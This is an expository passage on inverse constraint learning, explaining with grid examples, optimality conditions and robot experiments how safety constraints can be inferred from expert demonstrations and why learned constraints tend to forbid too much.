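# What demonstrations reveal about hidden constraints, and why learned constraints forbid too much

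## The problem of inferring constraints from behaviour

Constraint inference is the task of working out, from a skilled agent's recorded behaviour, which rules the agent was obeying. The learner has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions, and usually also knows the agent's goal. Machine-learning researchers call the problem inverse constrained reinforcement learning or inverse constraint learning, while control engineers call it constrained inverse optimal control. Most applications involve robots and vehicles.

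People want to infer constraints from behaviour because many rules are easier to follow than to write down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot in a kitchen. Someone who asks it for toast expects it not to break any plates, without having to say so. Other rules vary with circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that how much room a driver should leave when merging onto a motorway depends on speed, traffic and weather. An engineer who tried to list all such rules would forget some and misstate others. Experienced drivers follow them without a list, and their driving is easy to record.

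Constraints are hard to infer from a record of good driving because it contains no violations. The learner has to work out where the forbidden region lies from drivers who never entered it.

### The forward problem

The standard model of decision-making in steps is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, and a distribution of starting states. It often also includes a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a run of the policy produces a trajectory.

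A grid of nine cells is enough to show nearly everything that matters here:

| top-left | top-middle | top-right |
|---|---|---|
| **start** | **centre** | **goal** |
| bottom-left | bottom-middle | bottom-right |

The states are the cells, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. With nothing forbidden, the best policy is to go straight through the centre, which takes two steps.

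Much of the theory describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each state-action pair. The discounted version, which Yue, Li and Liu (2024) use in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, is

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent travels along the top of the grid and then stays at the goal, its occupancy is 0.1 for the start, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729 for the three top cells, and 0.6561 for the goal, which adds up to 1. The expected discounted reward of a policy is reward times occupancy, summed over all pairs and divided by $1-\gamma$. The expected discounted total of any other quantity that accumulates at each step can be calculated the same way, so a limit on that total is a linear inequality in $\rho$.

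A constrained Markov decision process adds a second such quantity, a cost $c(s,a) \geq 0$, together with a limit $\epsilon$. The forward problem is to find the best policy within the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \leq \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ the constraint is hard. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected total of zero means that no costly step may ever happen, and the constraint amounts to a set of forbidden states or state-action pairs. With $\epsilon > 0$ it is soft, and single steps may add to the total as long as the average stays within the limit. Suppose that entering the centre of the grid has a cost of 1 and that the limit is 0.45. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the direct route and the top route has an expected discounted cost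 of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so its policy is allowed, although half its runs go through the centre. Soft limits suit settings in which chance can push an agent somewhere it did not mean to go, but they are harder to infer, because a visit to a state no longer proves that the state is free of cost.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) treat hard constraints more concretely, as actions to delete from a nominal model that is deliberately too permissive. A generic model of a car might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road the law forbids speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular engine can manage no more than 4 m/s². Both limits are represented as sets of state-action pairs to remove, even though one is legal and the other physical. Removing these pairs can leave a state with no available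 actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, any action leading to such a state must also be removed, and Scobee and Sastry repeat this pruning until nothing more changes.

Work in continuous spaces replaces the forbidden set with a function. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, seek a policy that maximises expected reward while $c(x_t,u_t) \leq 0$ holds at every time step with probability one, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the control input. Here $c$ may take negative values, and a state-input pair is forbidden when $c$ is positive.

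### The inverse problem

The forward problem is to derive behaviour from rules. Constraint inference is the inverse problem, in which the learner is given the reward, a set of demonstrations, and the decision process without its constraint, and looks for the constraint.

An inferred constraint is acceptable only if the demonstrations are both permitted and optimal under it. A constraint that forbids anything the expert did forbids too much, and one that leaves a better course of action open forbids too little. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two requirements by calling a cost function "feasible" if and only if the expert's policy is an optimal policy of the constrained process that includes that cost function.

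Constraint inference is an ill-posed problem, meaning that different constraints explain the same demonstrations equally well, and the demonstrations alone cannot distinguish between them. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this with a grid in which an expert makes a detour, and shows three different forbidden regions that would each explain the path.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that an expert is maximising, has faced the same problem for longer. Scobee and Sastry recall that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. The trivial answer for constraints is at the opposite extreme. A constraint that permits only the expert's own moves makes the expert optimal because it leaves no alternatives to compare with. Such a constraint is perfectly consistent with the demonstrations but would be useless to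 a robot that had to do any other task.

### Why look for a constraint at all

A learner that only needs to do what the expert did can use behaviour cloning, which treats demonstrations as training examples and fits a function from states to actions. Its best-known weakness is that small errors compound, because one wrong move takes the learner to a state the expert never visited, where its next guess is worse. Even a flawless copy would cover only the tasks the expert performed, while a safety rule normally applies to more than one task. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, mention a self-driving car that has to keep clear of the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, hope that an inferred constraint can help in finding safe policies for new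 tasks and perhaps for machines that move differently, though the second is harder to achieve.

A learner could also encode the rule as a penalty, by adding a correction to the known reward that makes the expert's choice score highest. This works as well as a constraint on the original task but can fail in a new environment, as an example in the survey by Liu and colleagues shows. The shortest path to a destination passes through a certain state and earns 10, the second shortest avoids that state and earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the state explains this choice, since 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 is less than 9, and so does a constraint that forbids the state. If the longer path earns only 8 in a new environment, an agent with the penalty goes through the forbidden state, because 8.5 is more than 8, while an agent with the constraint still avoids it. The demonstrations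 imply that the penalty must be more than 1 but set no upper limit, and a penalty close to 1 fails once the shorter path's advantage grows slightly.

Yue and colleagues proved theorems that generalise this example in their 2025 paper. Transferred cost functions preserve safety wherever the critical regions of the old and new environments overlap, whereas differences in reward or dynamics can offset a transferred penalty. Ignoring constants, their upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn a constraint is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the bound for a penalty, or 10,000 times at a discount factor of 0.99. The extra samples go into estimating how much more reward each refused action would have brought. They may not be worth collecting for someone who will only run the learned policy in the environment where the demonstrations came from.

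In *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) learn a policy directly, along with an estimate of how safe each state is, without trying to reconstruct the constraints. They still want the policy to act safely in states that no demonstration covers, so they still have to decide what to believe about those states.

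### Why the reward is usually given

The set-up above assumes that the learner knows the reward. This is a strong assumption, but without it the ambiguity is much worse. Suppose that an expert on the nine-cell grid goes from start to goal by the top row, in four steps, when two would do. Perhaps the centre is forbidden. Perhaps it is allowed, but crossing it is as bad as taking three extra steps. Or perhaps the expert had an errand in the top row and wasn't avoiding the centre. All three explanations predict the same path, but they have different implications for what a robot with a different job should do. Chou and colleagues assume a known objective because, once a constraint can be treated as a penalty, it is unclear whether the demonstrator moved to avoid the penalty or to improve on its real objective. If the objective is known to be taking the fewest steps, only a constraint can explain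 the two extra steps.

Assuming a known reward is easier to defend for some tasks than for others. For a delivery robot, time to the goal or energy used may be a fair description of the objective. In an experiment on people walking around an obstacle on the floor, Scobee and Sastry first learned a reward from walks across the same space while it was empty, then inferred the constraint from what changed when the obstacle was there. Where neither option is available, errors in the assumed reward lead to errors in the inferred constraint. For example, if the assumed reward depends only on step count, the learner will infer a prohibition whenever the expert takes a detour to run an errand or avoid something they dislike.

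Current work still mainly assumes that the reward is known. Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as given and the constraint and dynamics as unknown, and leave the case of an unknown reward to an appendix. One reason to relax this assumption is that some data come from several people who want different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that existing approaches typically assume one expert, or several with identical objectives, and aim to infer the shared constraints and individual preferences together.

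### The grid, worked through

Suppose the expert on the nine-cell grid now takes the top route, going up to the top-left cell, two steps right, and down to the goal. The learner knows that each step costs 1, that moves always succeed, that there is a hard constraint on cells, and that the expert's route is the best one permitted. The learner has to infer which cells are forbidden.

Before any demonstration, each of the nine cells could be allowed or forbidden, so there are $2^9 = 512$ possible forbidden sets. The expert's route passes through five cells (the start, the three top cells and the goal), so all five must be allowed. The other four cells, the centre and the bottom row, could still be either, which leaves $2^4 = 16$ possible forbidden sets.

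So far the learner has used only the fact that the expert's route is permitted. The route is also optimal, so any shorter route must be forbidden. The direct path through the centre takes two steps instead of four. The expert used its first and last cells, so those are safe and the centre must be forbidden. That leaves 8 of the 16 sets.

Further reasoning cannot shrink the list, because the top route is optimal under all eight remaining sets, whether or not they forbid any of the three bottom cells. The only two-step path runs through the centre, and no three-step path exists, since the goal is two columns away in the same row and any detour adds steps in pairs. The bottom route takes four steps, the same as the top one, so the expert has no reason to prefer it even if it is open.

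Machine learning researchers call such a list a version space, the set of all hypotheses consistent with the data so far. Chou and colleagues brought the term into constraint inference, where the hypotheses are possible forbidden sets. A feature of the constraint is identifiable if it is the same in every member of the version space. Sometimes it is the same only up to a harmless equivalence. For example, doubling both a cost function and its limit leaves the permitted policies unchanged, so nobody could tell the doubled pair from the original. On the grid, the status of six cells is identifiable but the status of three is not, so the constraint as a whole is not identifiable.

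A learner can sometimes tell whether a state is forbidden even if the expert never visited it. The expert never entered the centre, yet its status is as certain as that of the start cell, because going there would have earned more reward. The bottom row is undecided because the expert had no reason to prefer it. Kim and colleagues come close to overlooking this difference between unvisited states when they remark that if two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to break the tie.

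Which sets of forbidden cells fit the demonstrations depends on how one treats a route that ties with the expert's. When Yue, Li and Liu explain the intuition behind their method, they count an equally good route that departs from the expert's as a violation too. At least one bottom cell would then have to be forbidden, which would leave seven possible sets and rule out the one containing only the centre. The formal definition later in the same paper is more cautious and attaches extra cost only to moves that would have earned strictly more than the expert's. This definition seems right for an expert that may simply have a habit of turning left. If the expert were known to choose at random between equally good routes, a long run of demonstrations without a single trip along the bottom would begin to suggest that something there is forbidden, but that inference rests on likelihoods and needs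 a model of how the expert chooses.

The eight surviving sets give the same result for the demonstrated task but different results for the next one. The smallest set, which contains only the centre, is the minimal constraint, meaning a consistent constraint that forbids as little as possible. The largest adds the whole bottom row, so it forbids every cell that the expert did not enter. Suppose the agent must next carry something from the bottom-left cell to the bottom-right. This takes two steps under the minimal constraint. If the true set is the centre and the bottom-middle cell, it takes six, up the left side, across the top and down the right. The other six sets each forbid at least one of the two corner cells, which makes the job impossible.

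When a learner chooses the largest set and the bottom row is in fact safe, its constraint is over-conservative: it forbids safe behaviour, in the extreme case everything the expert never did. Kim and colleagues write that constraint learning typically produces such constraints, and warn that they will generalise poorly to a new reward. The minimal constraint can instead permit unsafe behaviour. Nothing in the demonstration shows that the bottom row is safe, and if there is a hole in the floor of the bottom-middle cell, an agent with the minimal constraint will walk into it. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe both agents that avoid whatever was not demonstrated and agents that cross areas that may be unsafe because the reward on the far side is high. Many methods lean towards the minimal constraint, although the demonstration does not establish which error is better to risk.

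More demonstrations help, up to a point. Chou and colleagues ran the same count on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped obstacle, where the learner starts from $2^{25}$ possible sets, more than 33 million. One demonstration, together with the shorter routes the demonstrator did not take, reduced the number to 11,648, and four reduced it to 3. More demonstrations could not reduce it further, because no task on that grid has a shortcut through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

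The example raises two questions. What can a learner infer about the constraints from demonstrations, and under which assumptions about the expert, the reward and the environment? And how should the learner choose among the constraints that the demonstrations don't rule out?

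## What optimal demonstrations can prove about a forbidden region

In 2018 Chou and colleagues built a general method on the inference used to decide whether the centre of the nine-cell grid was forbidden. If the expert is optimal, any better way of doing the task must break a rule, so if it obeys all the rules the learner already knows, it must break the unknown one.

Control engineers usually describe a goal as a cost to minimise, such as path length or energy, instead of a reward to maximise. This task cost, $J$, has nothing to do with the cost $c(s,a)$ that a constraint limits. A cheaper trajectory is one that the expert would have preferred. Given a demonstration $\xi^*$, the inferred unsafe trajectories are

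$$\mathcal{T}(\xi^*) = \{\,\xi \in \mathcal{K} : J(\xi) < J(\xi^*)\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ contains the trajectories that start and finish where the demonstration did, follow the dynamics and stay within the limits of the controls. Leaving out any of these conditions would lead to false accusations. A car that slid sideways into a parking space would cover less ground than one that reversed in, but it is the wheels that prevent this, not a rule. The expert also has to be optimal or nearly so. If its cost may exceed the optimum by a factor of up to $1+\delta$, only trajectories that cost less than $J(\xi^*)/(1+\delta)$ are certain to be unsafe.

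### From cheaper trajectories to forbidden cells

The learner can list every lower-cost route on a small grid, but a continuous space has infinitely many, so Chou and colleagues sample them with an algorithm called hit-and-run. It treats each trajectory as a single point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from a point inside the set of lower-cost trajectories, it picks a random direction, finds how far it can go along that line without leaving the set, jumps to a random point within that range, and repeats. After enough jumps, the points cover the set evenly. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the set is an ellipsoid, and solving a quadratic equation gives the two ends of each range. For sets with more complicated shapes, the algorithm tries a random jump and narrows the range whenever it lands outside the set. Covering the set this way takes more samples.

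The learner then divides the space into $G$ cells and gives each one a variable $O_i$, which is 1 if cell $i$ is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Each demonstration and each cheaper trajectory adds one condition:

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} O_i = 0, \qquad \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cheaper trajectory}} O_i \geq 1.$$

A demonstration passes through no forbidden cell, and any trajectory that does better on the task's objective passes through at least one. An integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, searches for values that meet all these conditions at once. Cells can also represent quantities other than position. In one experiment they were ranges of steepness, for a robot that would slip on any slope of 0.05 or more, and one demonstration was enough to recover that limit exactly.

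A solver returns only one solution, which may mark a cell as forbidden merely because nothing rules this out. Chou and colleagues therefore test the cells one at a time. They declare a cell safe by setting its variable to 0, then check whether any solution remains. If none does, every consistent constraint forbids the cell, and it counts as guaranteed unsafe. On the nine-cell grid, the program has no solution if the centre is declared safe, because the direct route then has no forbidden cell to explain why the expert avoided it. If the bottom-middle cell is declared safe instead, a solution remains. The test needs at most $G$ runs of the solver, while listing every consistent constraint could require going through $2^G$ sets.

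A cell on a grid is proven safe only if an expert has visited it. The inferred trajectories require only that at least one cell in a group be forbidden, and forbidding more cells can't violate that requirement. A constraint that forbids everything the expert never did therefore meets every such requirement, no matter how many better-scoring trajectories the learner samples.

### Which state broke the rule

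A learner gains very little from knowing that a long trajectory is unsafe. Suppose the trajectory passes through $T$ different cells and the first and last are safe. At least one of the $T-2$ cells in between is forbidden, but it could be any of them. The learner can therefore rule out only the forbidden sets that contain none of these cells. If nothing is yet known about the cells, those sets make up a fraction $1/2^{T-2}$ of the possible sets, which is one in 256 when there are eight cells in between and half when there is only one.

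Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the demonstration fixed and vary a small part of it, ideally a single waypoint. The expert visited all the other states, so they are safe. If the altered trajectory does better on the expert's objective, the new waypoint must be unsafe. When the objective adds up from step to step, as path length does, improving one short stretch also improves the whole trajectory, so the algorithm can sample short stretches by themselves, which is faster.

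Learning about a forbidden region from an optimal demonstration depends on the system being able to move one waypoint and still reach the next. Chou and colleagues prove that if only one sequence of controls leads from one fixed waypoint to another, the learner has no alternative trajectory to compare with the demonstration. A robot that can step in any direction therefore reveals more about its constraints than a car with a wide turning circle, even if both must avoid the same obstacle.

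### Why only the outer shell is provable

Even with unlimited demonstrations, this method can prove only part of the forbidden region unsafe. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the region and $\partial\mathcal{A}$ its boundary, and suppose that the state can move by at most $\Delta x$ in one time step. According to the learnability theorem of Chou and colleagues, all the states that the learner can prove unsafe belong to the set

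$$\{\,x \in \mathcal{A} : \operatorname{dist}(x, \partial\mathcal{A}) \leq \Delta x\,\},$$

which is an outer shell as thick as one time step's movement.

To prove that a particular state is forbidden, the learner must know that every other state in the violating trajectory is safe. The states just before and after it must therefore lie outside the forbidden region, and they are at most $\Delta x$ away, so the state is within $\Delta x$ of the boundary. If a robot moves at most 10 cm per step and has to avoid a square pit 1 m across, the learner can prove at most that the outer 10 cm on each side is forbidden. It can never prove that any part of the inner square is forbidden, which is 80 cm across and makes up 64% of the pit.

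Shorter time steps make the shell thinner, and in continuous time it shrinks to the boundary itself, which has no area. Chou and colleagues can still prove cells unsafe from continuous demonstrations by checking trajectories only at intervals, but this weakens the guarantee. A trajectory better than the demonstrated one may cut across the forbidden region between two checks and also pass through a safe cell that no demonstration has visited. If all the other checked points are in cells known to be safe, the program wrongly marks that cell as guaranteed unsafe. In an experiment with a simulated car, it did this to a cluster of safe cells. Chou and colleagues prove that such errors can't be further from the true region than the system could travel during the sampled stretch, and in practice further demonstrations removed them.

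If the learner could prove the whole shell unsafe, not knowing about the interior would do little harm, because a robot that starts outside and moves at most $\Delta x$ per step must land in the shell before it can go deeper. Not knowing would matter for a robot that could move farther in one step and jump over the shell.

The learner can rarely prove the whole shell unsafe, however, because the task cost limits which lower-cost trajectories exist. When the cost is path length, as it often is in motion planning, a straight stretch of a demonstration has no lower-cost alternative to learn from. At the corner of an obstacle, the expert has to bend its path. Cutting the corner would be shorter, so the learner can prove the corner unsafe. Beside a long flat side, the expert moves in a straight line, and dipping into the obstacle would only lengthen the path. Going through a thick obstacle might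 be shorter than going around it, but such a trajectory has several states inside the obstacle, and the learner can't tell which of them are forbidden. For this reason, the guaranteed unsafe set in the experiment with a U-shaped obstacle in continuous space left out the areas next to long straight edges.

### What four demonstrations settled on a small grid

On the 25-cell grid with a U-shaped obstacle, Chou and colleagues measured how much the inferred trajectories add. The expert could also move diagonally and took the shortest permitted path. The grid was small enough for them to list every shorter route, so gaps in sampling could not affect the result. The table gives the number of forbidden sets that remained consistent with the data.

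| Demonstrations | Safe data alone | With inferred unsafe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

With safe data alone, each newly visited cell halves the number of possible sets. After four demonstrations, 256 sets ($2^8$) remain, so the expert had visited 17 cells and each of the other eight could be allowed or forbidden. Adding the inferred trajectories settled six of those eight. All six must have been identified as forbidden, because nothing can prove an unvisited cell safe on a grid.

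The learner can infer that at least one of the last two cells is forbidden, because otherwise the expert would have had a shorter route through them. That leaves three of the four ways to label the pair as safe or forbidden. No task on this grid has a shortcut through only one of the cells, so the learner can't tell which of the three is correct. Both cells lie in the outer shell, so the learnability theorem doesn't rule out learning whether each is forbidden. The obstacle is the task cost, and an expert that minimised something other than distance might reveal more.

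### What a known shape adds

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so dividing a robot gripper's position and orientation into ten intervals along each of six dimensions produces a million cells. A grid also contains no assumption about how cells relate to each other, so the learner can't use what it finds out about one cell to infer anything about its neighbours. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, address both problems by assuming that the forbidden region has a known kind of shape, such as a box, with unknown parameters.

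In the nine-cell grid, the expert's route over the top was consistent with eight possible forbidden sets, which differed only in the bottom row. If the learner also knows that the forbidden set is a rectangle, only two remain, the centre alone and the centre with the bottom-middle cell. A rectangle that covered the centre and the bottom-left cell would also cover the start, which is safe, and one that covered the centre and the bottom-right cell would cover the goal. The learner therefore knows that both bottom corners are safe, even though the expert never went there. A robot that has to carry something between those corners can take the six-step route over the top and be sure that it breaks no rule.

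In general, let $g(x,\theta)$ be a function that is positive when state $x$ is forbidden, where $\theta$ stands for the unknown dimensions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all values of $\theta$ that are consistent with the data, meaning that they allow every demonstrated state and forbid at least one state on every sampled cheaper trajectory. The guaranteed safe and unsafe sets contain the states on which all these values agree:

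$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{safe}} = \bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}}\{x : g(x,\theta)\leq 0\}, \qquad \mathcal{G}_{\text{unsafe}} = \bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}}\{x : g(x,\theta)> 0\}.$$

To classify a state, the learner checks whether any $\theta$ fits the data if the state is forbidden, and whether any fits if it is allowed. If no $\theta$ fits with the state forbidden, the state is guaranteed safe. If none fits with it allowed, it is guaranteed unsafe. If some $\theta$ fits in each case, the learner is unsure. A continuous space has too many states to check one by one, so another program starts from a guaranteed state and finds the nearest state that some consistent $\theta$ would classify differently. All closer states share the guarantee, so a planner can use whole blocks of space at a time.

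The outer shell still limits what the learner can prove, but less severely. Chou and colleagues show that the learner can prove a state unsafe only if the shape would imply it's unsafe when the demonstrated states are known to be safe and the whole shell is known to be forbidden. For a single box, forbidding the shell implies forbidding everything inside, so the learner may now be able to prove that the interior of the pit is unsafe.

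The guarantees are correct if the assumed shape of the region is correct. The true $\theta$ is then always consistent with the data, so anything on which all consistent values agree must be true. If the region is a union of boxes, the guarantees still hold when the learner allows too many boxes, because the spare ones can be empty, but it can prove less. Allowing too few invalidates the guarantees. The learner can begin with one box and add another whenever no choice of boxes fits the demonstrations, which gives a lower limit on the number it needs. Demonstrations can't provide an upper limit, because there may always be an obstacle that none of them came near.

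The learner's guarantees can be false when it uses too few boxes. In an experiment with another U-shaped obstacle, which takes three boxes to represent, two boxes were enough to fit the first two demonstrations, and the learner wrongly classified some safe ground as guaranteed unsafe. It could not have detected this error from those demonstrations. The third demonstration required a third box, and adding it removed the errors.

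When the true constraint had the shape the learner assumed, a few demonstrations were enough. From seven computer-generated demonstrations, the learner recovered almost exactly a six-dimensional box of permitted positions and orientations for a robot arm's gripper. Two were enough to recover limits on how fast a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, could rotate. A neural network trained on the same safe and unsafe trajectories was less accurate in both cases. The paper's explanation is that the network settles on a single constraint that roughly fits the data, while the learner considers all the constraints that fit exactly. The network did about as well as the learner on a diagonal bar, a shape that boxes with vertical and horizontal sides can only approximate.

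### Optimality conditions and active constraints

Inferring constraints from trajectories that score better on the objective than the expert's is difficult for systems with complicated dynamics, because such trajectories are hard to find. It also requires the expert's route to be close to the best permitted route, which is hard for a person to achieve. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) avoids both problems by requiring only that the demonstration be locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve its score.

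Mathematicians describe local optimality with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Suppose the expert minimises $J(\xi)$ subject to $g_t(\xi,\theta)\leq 0$ at each time step $t$, the unknown constraint, and $h_j(\xi)=0$, which covers the dynamics and the fixed start and goal. If the constraints are reasonably well behaved, every locally optimal trajectory has multipliers $\lambda_t$ and $\nu_j$ for which

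$$g_t(\xi,\theta)\leq 0,\quad h_j(\xi)=0,\quad \lambda_t\geq 0,\quad \lambda_t\,g_t(\xi,\theta)=0,$$

$$\nabla J(\xi)+\sum_t\lambda_t\nabla g_t(\xi,\theta)+\sum_j\nu_j\nabla h_j(\xi)=0.$$

In the last equation, called stationarity, the constraints balance the expert's incentive to lower the cost. The cost falls fastest in the direction $-\nabla J$, so the expert would move that way if the constraints didn't push back equally hard. The multiplier $\lambda_t$ measures how hard the constraint pushes at time $t$. The condition $\lambda_t g_t=0$, called complementary slackness, means that a constraint can push only where the trajectory touches its limit. Elsewhere, $g_t$ is negative, so $\lambda_t$ must be zero and the constraint drops out of the stationarity equation.

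A driver wants to travel at 120 km/h, with cost $J=(v-120)^2$, on a road with an unknown speed limit $\theta$. The constraint is $g=v-\theta\leq 0$, and its gradient is 1. If the driver travels at 100, the gradient of the cost is $2(100-120)=-40$, and stationarity requires $\lambda=40$. Because $\lambda$ is not zero, $v-\theta$ must be zero, so the limit is exactly 100. Another driver wants to travel at 90 and does so. The gradient of that driver's cost is zero, so $\lambda$ is zero, and the limit could be 90 or higher.

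The speed limit is an active constraint for the first driver, meaning that the behaviour is exactly at the limit and loosening it could change the behaviour. Only active constraints affect the balance, and only at the points where the behaviour touches them. At those points the learner finds out where the boundary is and which way it faces. Anything else it infers about the region comes from the assumed shape.

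Chou and colleagues recover the constraint by searching for a $\theta$ and a set of multipliers that satisfy the KKT conditions for every demonstration. Complementary slackness requires either a zero multiplier or a state on the boundary at each step, so the search becomes a mixed-integer program. The guaranteed safe and unsafe sets are defined as before, except that $\mathcal{F}$ now contains every $\theta$ that satisfies the KKT conditions. If the demonstrations are only roughly optimal, the program minimises the violations of stationarity and slackness instead of requiring them to be zero. The proof of the guarantee then no longer applies, because nobody knows in general how a given excess in cost translates into violations of the conditions.

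Chou and colleagues prove that locally optimal demonstrations can never show more states to be unsafe than globally optimal ones, because a globally optimal trajectory is also locally optimal and so satisfies the KKT conditions as well as further ones. In one of their examples, two demonstrations bend round a rectangular obstacle. If the learner can assume that these are the shortest of all permitted routes, it can prove that an area of ground is unsafe. If it can assume only that they are locally shortest, it can't prove any area safe or unsafe, because a horizontal line with no thickness would explain the routes equally well. The line would stop the middle waypoint of each route from moving in the direction that shortens it. In another arrangement, two separate lines could explain the routes, but the learner could rule them out because it knew that the obstacle was a single box, and only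 the true box fitted.

Assuming only local optimality is nevertheless safer when the expert is a person. Someone who walks round the left side of a building may not have noticed that the right side was shorter. A learner that assumes the route is the best possible will conclude that the right side is forbidden, while a learner that assumes only local optimality won't. The theorem also compares the KKT method with a learner that has found every better trajectory, which real learners can't do. In the experiments, the KKT method learned more than sampling did.

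In one of these experiments, a robot bartender with seven joints had to serve drinks without spilling them, hitting the furniture or coming too close to the customer. From five human demonstrations in virtual reality, the program recovered all 15 unknown dimensions in 17 seconds. Given the same demonstrations, the sampling method did not identify the bar top and the cabinet as unsafe. In another experiment, 23 unknown dimensions described a simulated quadrotor's constraints on buildings, tilt, rotation and thrust. Six demonstrations were enough to recover most of the information about these constraints, even though the learner was given only a wide range for the weights in the task cost.

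Other kinds of uncertainty about the cost can prevent the learner from proving anything. Chou and colleagues gave the learner demonstrations from which it could recover a whole obstacle if it knew the cost, then tried two sets of possible costs. The first set had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative, so the expert might have been trying to make its path as long as possible. The demonstrations were locally optimal for such an expert even without an obstacle, so the learner could prove nothing. The second set had 20 unknown weights, all positive, so every possible cost penalised long paths, and the learner recovered the whole obstacle. The number of unknown weights mattered less than whether some combination of them could explain the demonstrations without a constraint.

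Demonstrations give information only where they touch the constraint's boundary, so it helps to choose tasks that produce contact in useful places. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) model the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. They draw several plausible constraints from the model and find the most uncertain point on each one's boundary. They then choose a start and a goal for which the best route should touch the boundary at that point, and ask the expert for a demonstration between them. In simulation and on a real robot arm, this produced more accurate constraints than random starts and goals.

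The KKT approach requires known, differentiable dynamics, but Zhang and colleagues later used similar conditions with learned dynamics to train neural networks that represent constraints.

### Whether a recovered constraint really binds

The solver can also report a constraint as active when the expert was free to ignore it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* because they infer constraints from video and start with many candidates. Their system reduces each frame to the centres of the objects and a few tracked points on them, called keypoints. Each candidate is a simple geometric rule, such as keeping a point on a cup at least some distance from an obstacle, or keeping the line between two points close to vertical. The program then looks for limits and multipliers under which the demonstrations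 approximately satisfy the KKT conditions.

Most candidates are inactive throughout and are discarded. A candidate must be active at some moment, but that alone doesn't show that it influenced the demonstration. Suppose a robot arm passes a lamp and comes no closer than 40 cm. A rule to stay at least 40 cm from the lamp would be at its limit, and therefore active, at the closest point, even if the lamp had no effect on the route.

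Qiu and colleagues therefore loosen each remaining candidate a little, solve the problem again, and see how much harder it is to satisfy stationarity. For the driver who wants to drive at 120 but drives at 100, raising the proposed limit from 100 to 105 leaves room to spare, so the multiplier has to be zero. Nothing now balances the gradient of −40, and the demonstration no longer looks optimal. The driver who is content at 90 also exactly meets a proposed limit of 90, but raising it to 95 changes nothing because there was no gradient to balance. They keep candidates of the first kind, which are needed to explain the demonstration, and discard those whose loosening makes almost no difference.

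The result of the test depends on the assumed task cost. If the arm avoided the lamp because of glare and the assumed cost omitted glare, the rule about the lamp would pass as a genuine constraint. A rule that fails the test may still exist. The road has a speed limit even if the driver is content at 90, and a faster driver would need to know it. Discarding the rules that fail leaves a planner free to do more, but it also means treating a lack of evidence for a rule as permission.

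In tests with known true values, the recovered limits were accurate to within a few centimetres. The error in the required distance from an obstacle was 1.1 cm for a simulated car-like robot and 2.1 cm for a real one. In 1,000 simulated trials, every route planned with the learned rule kept the required distance and reached its goal. Pulling a rope past an obstacle was harder, and the simulated plans avoided the obstacle in 92% of trials. When random errors of about 1 cm were added to each keypoint coordinate in the car task, the recovered distance was off by 1.5 cm. Errors of 20 cm put it off by 19 cm, but the noise never changed which constraints were active.

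## The set of cost functions that explain the same expert

A list of forbidden cells can describe a hard constraint but not a soft one, because a learner facing a soft limit also needs to know how much each step adds to the total. It has to find a cost function, which assigns a number to every state-action pair, and infinitely many of these may explain the same expert. Yue, Li and Liu work out which ones do. They first assume that the learner knows the reward, the dynamics and the expert's policy exactly, so limited data causes no errors.

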